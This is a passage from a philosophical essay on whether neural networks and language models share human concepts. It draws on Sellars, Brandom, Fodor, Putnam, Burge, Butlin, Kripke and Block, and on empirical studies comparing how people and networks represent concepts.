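Brandom and the philosopher Ulf Hlobil have since defined inferential roles precisely. Their theory, implication-space semantics, adapts work on logic by Jean-Yves Girard and Daniel Kaplan. Hlobil (2026) explains in *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics* that they want to allow for material inferences that further information can defeat. For example, if a middle-aged man has chest pain that spreads to his left arm, we can infer that he is probably having a heart attack. This inference is no longer good if we add that his heart tracing and blood tests are normal and that the pain gets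 worse when he breathes in or moves.

The theory starts with a set of sentences. A *candidate implication* is a pair ⟨X, Y⟩, where X is a set of premises and Y is a set of possible conclusions. We read it as "If everything in X holds, then at least one thing in Y does." I is the set of good candidate implications. If ⟨X, ∅⟩ is in I, where ∅ is the empty set, then the sentences in X are incompatible.

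Now take a sentence *a* and consider every context ⟨W, Z⟩ to which we could add it. Some of these contexts give a good implication when *a* joins the premises, and some do so when it joins the conclusions:

Prem(*a*) = {⟨W, Z⟩ : ⟨W ∪ {*a*}, Z⟩ is in I}

Conc(*a*) = {⟨W, Z⟩ : ⟨W, Z ∪ {*a*}⟩ is in I}

The sign ∪ means that we pool the members of two sets. Prem(*a*) shows what *a* helps to support or rule out, and Conc(*a*) shows what supports it. Two sentences have the same content if they have the same Prem and the same Conc. (Hlobil calls each of these sets a "range of subjunctive robustness", and strictly he defines a role as the class of everything that shares such a range. This makes no difference when we ask whether two sentences have the same role.)

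The example of John's tie shows how this works. Let G be "The tie is green", L "The tie looks green", E "The tie is under electric light" and U "The tie is blue", and assume the tie is all one colour. The table shows whether each of three contexts belongs to the Prem of G and whether it belongs to the Prem of L.

| Context | What we add to G or L | In Prem(G)? | In Prem(L)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨∅, {G}⟩ | "So the tie is green" | Yes | Yes |
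| ⟨{E}, {G}⟩ | "It is under electric light, so it is green" | Yes | No |
| ⟨{U}, ∅⟩ | "It is blue", which would have to be incompatible | Yes | No |

The first row shows that if a tie looks green, we may normally infer that it is green. The second shows that the lamps defeat this inference but not the trivial inference from "It is green" to itself. The third shows that a blue tie can look green but cannot be green. Either of the last two rows is enough to show that "is green" and "looks green" have different contents.

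These definitions assign roles to whole sentences. Hlobil extends the theory by building its basic items out of properties and objects, which one may think of as predicates and names. A word like "red" then contributes to the role of every sentence of the form "*x* is red".

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to accounts of this kind because people understand new sentences by knowing their parts, and they argued that inferential roles could not be built up from parts in this way. Brandom replies in his Lund lecture, *Roles and Reasons* (2025), that for logical words they can. To get the role of "The tie is not green", we swap the Prem and Conc of "The tie is green". Suppose we know that the tie is green or blue. If we add the premise "It is not green", we can conclude "It is blue". If we instead remove that premise and put "It is green" among the conclusions, the inference is still good,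 because at least one of "It is green" and "It is blue" must hold. Brandom gives similar rules for "and", "or" and "if". These rules don't show how to work out the role of a phrase like "dark red" from its two words.

A person cannot run through all the contexts in Prem and Conc, and Brandom asks for much less. He suggests that to grasp the concept of a lion, someone must be able to tell some good implications from some bad ones, even if she makes mistakes. She should take a lion's hunger as a reason to expect it to attack a nearby gazelle, but not a large rock. She must also have some sense of which further facts would undermine that inference. It fails if an elephant has squashed the lion, but not if a beetle moves on a distant branch.

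### Full agreement on labels and none on implications

An invented example shows how far labels and roles can come apart. Two responders, P and Q, look at 100 colour swatches in daylight and say "red" or "not red" of each. They give the same answer every time, so their label agreement is 100/100, or 1. We then ask whether they accept four implications:

1. It is red, so it is coloured.
2. It is red, so it is not also green all over.
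3. It is scarlet, so it is red.
4. It looks red and we are in daylight, so it is red.

The first two test what follows from "red" and belong to its Prem. The other two test what supports it and belong to its Conc. Suppose that P accepts all four and Q accepts none. We can measure their overlap by dividing the number of implications that both accept by the number that at least one accepts:

role overlap = 0/4 = 0.

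Implication-space semantics determines whether two roles are identical, but it does not include a measure of how close they are.

Q's score could have two explanations. Q may understand the questions and reject each implication, in which case it is hard to believe that Q means red by "red". Or Q may be a classifier that can only output two labels, so it cannot respond to the questions. Nothing would then follow from "red" for Q, so Q would not be disagreeing with P about what follows from it. By Sellars's standard, Q would have labelled the swatches without describing them.

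Every implication on the list is good, so a third responder, R, who said yes to everything would have an overlap of 4/4 with P. If we add four bad implications, such as "It is red, so it is round" and "It is heavy, so it is red", P rejects them and R accepts them, so their overlap falls to 4/8. A test therefore needs both good and bad implications to check whether a responder meets Brandom's requirement that a thinker should tell them apart.

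We could also count each swatch and each of the four original implications as a single item. P and Q would then agree on 100 of the 104 items, or about 96 per cent, even though there is no inference involving "red" that they both accept. The figure depends on how much weight we give a swatch compared with an implication, and Sellars's account supplies no weights.

### How much overlap makes two roles the same?

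The formal definition of sameness is strict, since a single difference in Prem or Conc gives two sentences different contents. If we defined each person's concepts by the implications she accepts, hardly any two people would share a concept. A toxicologist accepts implications of "arsenic" that most of us have never considered. Brandom can say that the good implications belong to a shared language, and that the toxicologist and the rest of us each grasp some of them. This explains how people with different beliefs can share a concept, but we still need to know how much a person or a network has to grasp to share it.

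*Handout for Lecture III* (Brandom, 2025) defines a relation weaker than sameness, in which one sentence can replace another as a premise without spoiling any good implication. His example is that "Pedro is a donkey" can replace "Pedro is a mammal". This relation can easily fail when inferences are defeasible. "Tweety is a penguin" implies "Tweety is a bird", but it can't replace that premise in "Tweety is a bird, so Tweety can fly". We can use the relation to check whether one role includes another, but not to measure how much two roles have in common when neither includes the other.

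Sellars thought that meanings could be more or less alike, just as a bishop in chess is more like a castle than like a knight, so he did not expect a fixed threshold for sameness of meaning. Which similarities matter depends on why we are classifying. In Euclidean geometry, the angles of a triangle always add up to 180 degrees, while in some Riemannian geometries they add up to more. Sellars counts the word "triangular" in both geometries as a •triangular• if we ignore what is special to each, but the two words have different roles if we care about the sum of the angles. He treats "simultaneous" in classical and relativistic physics similarly.

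This flexibility makes the account harder to use as a test. Someone who wants a network to sort fabric samples may reasonably count its "red" as a •red• based on the labels, while someone who wants it to advise drivers will care about what it infers from a red light. Sellars gives neither a reason to call the other's standard wrong, so two researchers could agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about whether it shares our concept.

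It is also unclear which implications should count. Hlobil leaves it to doctors to decide whether the inference about chest pain is good, and to lawyers to decide about contracts. His theory takes their verdicts as given and does not separate those that help fix a word's meaning from those that record what people have found out. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already noticed that building empirical generalisations into the rules of a language might often force scientists to change the language when they changed their minds. Sellars accepted much of this consequence, writing that modern science deliberately produces "mutant conceptual structures". But if any change in what people infer can change the concept, it is difficult to say whether a network has a different concept of red or the same concept and a false belief about red things.

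Any comparison of roles also has to assume what other words mean. If Q uses "coloured" to mean "striped", then Q is right to reject "It is red, so it is coloured", and we learn nothing about Q's "red" from the answer. We could test "coloured" by its own implications, but those contain other words whose meanings might also differ.

In a comparison of Sellars with the philosopher Donald Davidson, Gauker (2025) makes the more basic objection that Sellars never clearly explains what the moves and transitions are. Suppose a program prints "It is coloured" whenever it has printed "It is red". Has it made an inference, or only produced two sentences in the right order? Sellars does distinguish thinking out loud from parroting, on the grounds that a thinker's utterances fit together and fit their context in a way that a parrot's do not, but he doesn't say how well they have to fit.

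## Other accounts of when two thinkers share a concept

Sellars has to worry about which inferences count towards a concept only because he thinks inference helps determine which concept a thinker has. Jerry Fodor thought it did not. In his theory, usually called atomism, a concept is a symbol in the mind, and it is a concept of dogs because there is a lawlike link between dogs and the symbol. A vet and a two-year-old believe different things about dogs, but they both have the concept if dogs reliably set off the right symbol in each of them. The vet may recognise dogs by their teeth and the child by their bark, but for Fodor that affects how the link works, not which concept they have. This makes it easy to see how the child can learn from the vet about the same animals she already thinks about.

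The link between a symbol and a property has to be lawlike because correct labels might depend on something that only happens to go with dogs. A law also covers cases that never arise, such as the imaginary animal with a heart and no kidney. Fodor can therefore say that the symbols of Quine's heart-sorter and kidney-sorter are linked to different properties, without considering what either sorter infers.

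Atomism makes reliable discrimination much more important than Sellars does. If a lawlike link to sweaters produces the sweater classifier's correct labels, those labels are evidence of what fixes the concept, and the classifier's inability to output anything about hot washes doesn't matter. Fodor would still want more, because he thought that thinkers build thoughts out of concepts. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, insist that "brown" must mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat" if the meaning of a phrase is to depend on the meanings of its words. A classifier that can output only "sweater" or "shoe" can't combine those words into phrases.

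### The problem of error

Theories like Fodor's have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose dogs trigger a symbol in someone's mind, and a fox in poor light sometimes does too. We want to say that the symbol means *dog* and that she has mistaken a fox for a dog. But the fox triggers the symbol just as the dog does, so perhaps it means *dog or fox*, and she has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes we would want to exclude, including LSD and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

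One answer is that a symbol means only what causes it in normal conditions, with good light and a clear view. That excludes the distant fox. But even in perfect light, a dog causes the symbol through an image on the retina, so we still need a reason to say that the symbol is about the dog and not the image. It is also unclear why a symbol that means *dog* in good light should still mean *dog* at dusk.

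Fodor's own answer was that the dependence between the links is asymmetric. Foxes set off the symbol only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too. But if the thinker learned to recognise foxes, foxes would stop setting it off and dogs would still do so.

We can try this on the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. If we remove the snow from the photographs, wolves no longer produce the label "wolf". If we remove the wolves and leave the snow, the label stays. The link with wolves depends on the link with snow and not the other way round, so by Fodor's standard the label is about snow, even if it is correct for every photograph in the collection. (The classifier learned to respond to snow because somebody had labelled the wolves, but Fodor is concerned with how the links depend on each other now.)

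It is much harder to find out how the links in a person's mind depend on each other. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor must ask whether the links in actual thinkers depend on each other as he claims, and not just consider hypothetical thinkers who meet his conditions. Matching labels would not settle this, because they show what triggers a response but not which links would survive if the others were lost.

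### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Fodor's theory is a form of externalism, since on his theory what a concept is about depends on something outside the thinker. The best-known argument for externalism is a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and drinking glasses is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who says "water" whenever Oscar would and draws the same conclusions from it. But Oscar's word refers to H₂O, while his double's refers to XYZ. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water", he would be wrong, although he could not discover this by any test he could carry out.

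Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, described a contrasting case. A patient who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other condition. If so, he shared the doctor's concept even before the correction, although he made an inference that the doctor rejects.

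If both verdicts are right, even broad behavioural matching is neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing a concept. Examining a network's internals would not settle the Twin Earth case either. Suppose engineers on each planet train a classifier on photographs of rivers, and the two sets of photographs are identical pixel for pixel. If the starting weights and training procedure are also the same, the trained networks will be identical. Yet if their labels are about anything, one network's "water" is about H₂O and the other's is about XYZ.

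Sellars's followers have a partial answer. By 1974, Sellars counted responses to the speaker's surroundings as part of a word's role, so his followers can say that Oscar's word and his double's have different roles because different liquids prompt their use. They can also say that the patient's word has the role his community gives it.

Psychologists may feel that Putnam is no longer discussing concepts in their sense, since Oscar and his double think in exactly the same way. Shea avoids some of this confusion by distinguishing a concept from a *conception*, the information that a thinker uses to sort things and reason about them. Oscar and his double have the same conception of "water" but refer to different things, while the doctor and the patient refer to the same disease despite having different conceptions of it. Somebody who claims that a network has our concept of arthritis might mean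 that the network refers to arthritis or that it has roughly our information about it, and these claims need different evidence.

### Could a chatbot borrow our concepts?

Burge's patient can think about arthritis partly because he speaks a language in which other people know what "arthritis" means. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some machines could benefit in the same way. He compares GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained to predict the next word of a text, with an imagined medical chatbot that questions patients and advises them. Both take in and produce only text, but he thinks the chatbot could share our concepts of skin and rashes and GPT-3 could not. In outline, he argues:

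1. What a system represents depends on its function, because its parts have the job of carrying whatever information it needs to perform that function.
2. GPT-3's function is to continue texts, and for this it needs only information about words.
3. The chatbot's function is to diagnose patients, so it would probably represent their skin and their rashes.
4. If the chatbot can also recombine its representations freely, and lets our use of words guide its own, then it can share our concepts.

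Butlin uses "recombining" to mean that a system able to represent "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" can also represent "my skin is green". He illustrates the rest of step 4 with a chatbot that describes a marker-pen drawing on somebody's arm as a tattoo. If the user corrects the chatbot and it changes how it uses the word, it has done much the same as Burge's patient. It can also keep track of headaches by relying on people who say they have one, as somebody might rely on a friend with better hearing to tell her when a curlew is calling.

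Butlin thinks a chatbot that has never had a headache just has an unusual kind of incomplete understanding. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from infancy, but she earned a degree, wrote books in English, and may well have understood the word "red".

The contrast between steps 2 and 3 is doubtful, because a system that predicts text might do better by keeping track of what the text is about. For example, the next move in a written record of a chess game is easier to predict if one knows where the pieces are. By step 1, a part of the system that tracked the pieces would represent the board. Butlin considers a related objection, that GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent on a trivia test without being shown any examples. He replies that it may have learned only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. But the chatbot might likewise have learned only that "see a doctor" often follows "rash",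 since a system's purpose shows which information would be useful to it but doesn't show whether it has that information.

The contrast also applies less clearly to newer systems. Butlin holds that only the purposes that shaped a system count, not the uses people find for it later. Developers now commonly train text-prediction models further by rewarding useful or correct answers. By his standard, this further training could give the models purposes that are not purely linguistic.

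Step 4 requires the chatbot to follow competent speakers, not just whoever spoke last. If it agreed that drawings are not tattoos, but also agreed that freckles are tattoos when a user said so, its changes of mind would not show that it was deferring to anyone who knew. (Whether a language model can follow a norm at all, or only change its output, is a separate dispute.) The chatbot must also already be a thinker of some kind, because Burge takes for granted that the patient has concepts, and his argument helps determine which one. A parrot that learns to say "arthritis" does not acquire the concept by living among experts.

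But if Butlin is right, a chatbot could give answers about headaches that no person would give and still share our concept of a headache. A poor match with human answers would then be weaker evidence against a shared concept than Sellars would think, and we would learn more from how the chatbot responds to good and bad corrections.

### If every connection counts

Fodor and Lepore object to any theory that identifies concepts by their connections with other concepts. They imagine two people, one of whom thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. If every connection counts, the two have different concepts of Nebraska, so they could not even disagree about it. As with the toxicologist's "arsenic", the same goes for almost any concept and any two people. On such a theory, a network would fail to share our concepts, but so would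 other people.

One reply is that only some inferences count, and that those about distances from Guadalajara do not. This is plausible for mathematics. Shea reports evidence that children come to grasp division by acquiring a small group of ideas together. The key idea is that repeated division makes a quantity smaller but never reduces it to zero. An examiner could reasonably test a network on that idea and ignore most of its other inferences about numbers. It is harder to find a core set of ideas for "dog" or "arthritis". The inference from "She has arthritis" to "Her joints are affected" looks as central as any, yet Burge's patient seems to have the concept without accepting it. Fodor and Lepore add that the reply depends on separating truths of meaning from truths of fact, which they, like Quine, think nobody can do.

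Others reply that two people's concepts only need to be similar. Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity can replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true if Nixon is in a coma. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but if we said that somebody wanted something *like* a diamond, we could not explain why she refuses the imitation. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which respect that is.

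These are good objections to replacing sameness with similarity everywhere. They are less effective against the view that two people's concepts must refer to exactly the same things but their conceptions need only be similar.

### Measuring similarity between networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a way to make similarity between concepts precise, which Fodor and Lepore call state-space semantics. A network might represent each face as a point in a space, with dimensions for properties such as the width of the nose, so that similar faces lie close together. On Churchland's account, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in such a space. Fodor and Lepore asked how we could compare positions in two people's spaces without first knowing that the dimensions meant the same in both. They said this raises the problem of sameness of meaning again.

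Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same *m* inputs and record the activations that each input produces.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

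Suppose that in one network the distance between a red and a purple sample is 1, between the red and a green sample 4, and between the purple and the green 3. If the same distances in a second network are 2, 8 and 6, the correlation between the two sets is 1, because only the scale differs. If they are 4, 1 and 3, the correlation is about −0.93. The two networks can have different numbers of units, because the comparison uses only the distances within each network.

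Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They supplied the samples in four codings, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three codings represented how much light each sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, as 12 decimals, as 96 ones and zeros, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth, the "sequential" coding, gave only the three digits of the sample's place in a list that ran through the colours in order. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each coding. Every network had three units in its middle layer, where they measured the distances.

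Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same coding, above 0.8 between networks with different wavelength codings, and somewhat lower between wavelength and sequential networks. A second experiment varied the number of middle units. Networks with three to ten units had an average correlation of 0.934 with others trained on the same coding. The correlation between wavelength and sequential networks fell to about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed mostly to shorter training.

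This shows that one can compare networks of different sizes without matching up their units. It is weaker evidence that different senses lead to the same concepts, because the three wavelength codings were already alike before any training. Two of them had a correlation of nearly 1, and each of these had a correlation of about 0.6 with the third. The sequential coding, which gave the lower figures, was almost unrelated to them.

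Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions in Laakso and Cottrell's networks are units and their levels of activation, while the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties like nose width. Even with a perfect method for matching activations, we would need a further argument to show that matching activations have matching contents.

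The sequential networks support this reply. They never received information about light, so one of them could learn to label samples 1 to 115, the reds, as "red" without anything in it being about colour. Yet in the first experiment its internal distances still partly resembled those of networks that did receive wavelengths. Two networks that learn to sort the same items into the same five groups should have somewhat similar internal distances, because items in one group tend to end up close together. To that extent, the measure reflects the agreement in labels and doesn't explain it. It also pairs points by the sample that caused them, so it relies on the kind of causal link that Fodor thought was enough by itself to determine content.

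Researchers have continued to use the method since the dispute ended. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) describe how researchers now compare distances this way between individuals, between species, and between brains and computer models.

### Sameness for a purpose

The last reply to the holism objection uses Sellars's idea that which similarities matter depends on why we are classifying. We need to separate someone's concept of a diamond from her concept of an imitation to explain why she refused an imitation diamond, but not to find out whether she can sort shiny stones from dull ones. Shea mentions a similar view of communication, on which two people understand each other if their thoughts refer to the same thing and share some of the conceptions that matter in the context. For example, two people planning a drive across Nebraska need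 to agree about its roads, but not about Guadalajara.

On Sellars's account, two researchers can apply different standards to the same network. If each states a purpose, that purpose determines which questions belong in the test, and the claim that the network shares our concept becomes easier to check. But a network that succeeds at one purpose may not succeed at another.

### How far people differ from one another

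The holism objection assumes that people differ in many of their connections between concepts, and psychologists have tried to measure how much. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person compared a single target, such as a finch, with 36 pairs of other items from the same set, answering questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice.

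People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, so they were not guessing. Marti and colleagues put agreement between different people at 50 per cent on average, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across targets. The figures well below 50 per cent cannot be simple rates of agreement, because if a share *p* of people choose the first option, two people picked at random will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than a half.

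Their main analysis does not depend on those figures. They used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The model allowed for inconsistency in each person's answers and favoured fewer groups where possible. This gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was roughly 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. Participants typically guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

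These groups may not have different concepts. One person may compare a penguin with a whale by where they live and another by their ancestry, even if both know the same facts. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" The experiment found similar numbers of groups, which partly answers this worry. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that they may have disagreed about what "graceful" means. An externalist would add that the experiments measured conceptions rather than concepts, since people who differ about which animals resemble finches may all be thinking about finches.

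Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, a preprint, compared people's own definitions. They asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is..." for nine concepts, in 100 to 150 characters. A language-processing program turned each definition into a list of numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings should lie in similar directions. For two definitions *v* and *w*, scaled to length 1, the dissimilarity is

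δ = (1 − *v* · *w*)/2,

where *v* · *w* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The "sharedness" of a concept is 1 minus the dissimilarity expected between two random people. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket".

Two unrelated definitions, with a product of 0, would score 0.5, so a score of 0.787 does not mean that people share 79 per cent of the concept. The average product for a definition of "rose" and a definition of "flower" was 0.596, which gives 0.798 on the same scale. Two people's definitions of "plant" were therefore slightly less similar, on average, than a definition of "rose" and a definition of "flower".

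These differences in wording were only weakly related to how people used the concepts. Participants also chose which of two descriptions better fitted their understanding of each word, for instance a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant". The program predicted their choices correctly 63.0 per cent of the time from their own definitions and 60.6 per cent of the time from somebody else's. About four fifths of the participants were not native speakers of English, so some of the variation may come from how they write rather than what they think.

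Both studies make it unreasonable to expect a network to match any one person perfectly, though neither shows that people fail to share concepts. A fairer test compares, for each question, how often the network agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. For example, nearly everyone agrees that seals are slippery, but people disagree about whether they are graceful, so a network that answers "no" to both questions differs from nearly everyone only on the first. The reason people disagree also matters. *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, by Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, distinguishes disagreement caused by an item being near the boundary of a category from disagreement caused by differences in people's concepts.

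On such a test, a network can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each question in a series has two possible answers, and 70 per cent of people give one while 30 per cent give the other. If people answer each question independently, two random people will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A network that always gives the majority answer will agree with a random person 70 per cent of the time, even though hardly anyone may give the majority answer to every question. We therefore need to check whether the network's pattern of answers resembles that of any actual group of people, as well as measuring average agreement.

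## Whether agreement on every response would be enough

Suppose a network passed that check too, and its answers matched those of one real person on every question. Some of the questions could be about inferences. If we ask "It is red, so is it coloured?", we can record and compare the answer "yes" like any other. Sellars complained that Firth had described only when the child says "red", and not what she infers from it. A test that also covers inferences seems to meet this complaint. Perhaps, then, Sellars's objection applies only to narrow matching, and a network that agreed with us about everything would share our concepts.

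### What a finite test leaves open

A network could be tested with 20 yes-or-no questions about dogs, some asking whether a picture shows a dog and others asking whether an inference about dogs is a good one. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rules for answering them, each giving a different set of answers. If we ask the network 15 of the questions and it answers as a person does, that excludes most of the rules, but each of the five untested questions could still go either way, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the results. One of these is the person's, and the other 31 differ from it on at least one untested question. Questions about inferences narrow the possibilities no more than pictures do, because each answer of either kind halves the number of remaining rules.

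The 32 rules need not be equally likely, so the chance of a full match need not be 1 in 32. Suppose we choose the 15 questions at random and the network disagrees with the person on just one of the 20. The chance that our test misses it is 5/20, or 25 per cent. For two disagreements, the chance of missing both is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5 per cent, and for three it is below 1 per cent. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that disagreements are rare among these 20 questions. But we can't extend the calculation to the whole concept of a dog, because nobody can list all the questions that matter to it and draw from them at random.

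### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made a more radical point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Somebody works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. Suppose she has never before added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit, and Kripke chose a small one for convenience.) A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57
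- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. Kripke asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition.

She may say that she learned to put two heaps together and count the result, but the sceptic can suggest an equally odd meaning for "count". A more promising reply appeals to what she *would* have said if asked earlier about 68 and 57. That would go beyond any finite record, as agreement on all 20 questions goes beyond agreement on 15. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so there is no answer she would give. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. What she means has to determine what she *should* answer, and if it were simply whatever she would answer, her mistakes would be correct answers to some other sum.

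Looking inside a network has an advantage over testing it, because an engineer can calculate its output for numbers nobody has tried and might find a part that changes the output once a number reaches 57. But if the network outputs 5 for 68 + 57, she still has to decide whether it is adding incorrectly or quadding correctly. Kripke points out that calling a machine's output a malfunction requires a standard, which normally comes from what the designer intended.

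*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) describes a rule built into a system's architecture, which is something between a record of behaviour and a designer's intention. A system can have such a rule and usually break it because other parts interfere, and it can also behave in line with a rule that isn't built in. If we found a mechanism for addition in the network and a fault that disrupted it for large numbers, we would have some reason to call the answer 5 a mistake. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why the fault is not part of the rule.

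Kripke's puzzle applies equally to people and networks, so it gives no reason to say that people share the concept of addition and networks don't. Kripke attributes a solution to Wittgenstein, without endorsing it, on which we count someone as meaning addition if her answers agree with ours often enough and she fits into our practice of checking and correcting one another. On that view, a network that agreed with us and took correction might also count as meaning addition.

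### A machine that looks up its answers

Put Kripke's sceptic aside and suppose that a machine would agree with a person on every question anybody might ask. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could do this without thinking. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

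1. Somebody types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

Block describes a machine that has a sensible reply to anything a person could type. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation started.

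Block is arguing about intelligence, but one can adapt his example to concepts. If we ask the machine whether a red kite is coloured, it looks up a stored "Yes". If we ask about a red balloon, it looks up a separate "Yes". If we deleted the first entry, the machine would still answer correctly about the balloon, because the only connection between the two answers is that the same programmers wrote them. A person who stopped believing that red things are coloured would change both answers. The machine passes any test of broad matching that fits into the hour, yet it doesn't infer anything.

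One objection is that nobody could build a machine that memorises a response for every possible conversation. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2015), in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, reports his calculation from the laws of physics that a memorising machine could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

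Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the view that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to reply sensibly, and a single possible exception refutes that view. The same reply works against the premise that anything which gives all the same responses has the same concept, but not against the weaker claim that agreement is good evidence of a shared concept. Shieber's calculation supports this weaker claim, because if no memorising machine can last more than a few seconds, anything that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than memorising.

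One could also amend the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that an opponent who does this concedes the main point, because the amendment is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Real language models are not lookup tables. They respond to sentences that nobody has ever written, and no model stores a list of all possible conversations. But a system can look up some answers and work out others. Block suggests such a hybrid, with a fairly small store of conversations and a few tricks for handling the rest. If a model's training text included the questions on a test, its score may partly reflect memory. Even without memorised answers, two trained networks can give the same answers by different computations.

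This doesn't mean that a system must work as we do. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but reason by different mechanisms, and he thinks calling them unintelligent would be chauvinism. He says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what that richness is. The machine example therefore shows that internal processing matters, but not how similar a network's processing must be to ours.

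### Conforming to a rule and following it

Sellars would say that the lookup machine also fails to follow rules, which he thought using a concept involves. He held that a creature can behave as a rule requires without following it. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" he discusses the dance by which a honeybee shows other bees where to find nectar. The bee's turns fit a pattern because dancing that way has helped bees to survive, but the bee does not intend to produce the pattern and has no idea that a turn could be wrong.

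Consulting a rule before following it can't be all that distinguishes people from bees, because, as Sellars saw, requiring consultation every time leads to a regress. To consult a rule for using "red", a speaker would have to understand the words it is stated in, and she would need further rules for using those. So at least some rule-following must happen without consultation.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, uses Brandom's names for two mistaken views of rules. *Regulism* is the view that following a rule always means consulting a statement of it, and *regularism* is the view that a rule is only a regularity in behaviour. Regularism cannot explain error, because if the rule were just the pattern in somebody's answers, then answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be part of the pattern, so it could not count as an error.

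Sellars's own solution relies on training. Adults who know the rules of a language correct a child until she follows them. At first she conforms to the rules without grasping them. Later she can criticise what she and others say, and train children of her own.

Sellars didn't think reliability was enough for knowledge. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees is good evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, and a child's remark "This is green" can be good evidence in the same way. But in sections 35 to 37 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, he argues that her remark expresses knowledge only if it has authority and she recognises that authority. She therefore has to know that when people say "This is green" in suitable conditions, the thing usually is green.

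This looks circular, because she could apparently learn that her reports are reliable only from earlier observations that already counted as knowledge. Sellars answers that those observations need not have been knowledge when she made them. Once she understands colours and lighting, she can remember saying "green" in good light and count those occasions as evidence.

Someone can have a concept without meeting this requirement. A man who wrongly distrusts his eyesight doesn't accept the authority of his own reports, but he can still wonder whether a tie is green, so he has the concept. And much of what Sellars asks for is more inferences, such as from "I called it green, but the light was poor" to "I may be wrong", which a test of broad matching could include. Brandom's parrot is a better example of what such a test might leave out.

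A parrot might squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, and a child might say "red" of the same things. According to Brandom, the child commits herself to the thing being coloured and gives up any right to call it green. Other people can ask for her reasons, and she has to take the remark back if she turns out to be wrong. The parrot makes no such commitment, and training it to squawk "coloured" after "red" would not change that.

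Unlike the child, an ordinary parrot infers nothing from "red", and nobody holds it to what it says. We can't learn from this example which of these is needed to have the concept, but we might learn it from language models, because they produce many of the inferences.

### Whether language models have conceptual roles

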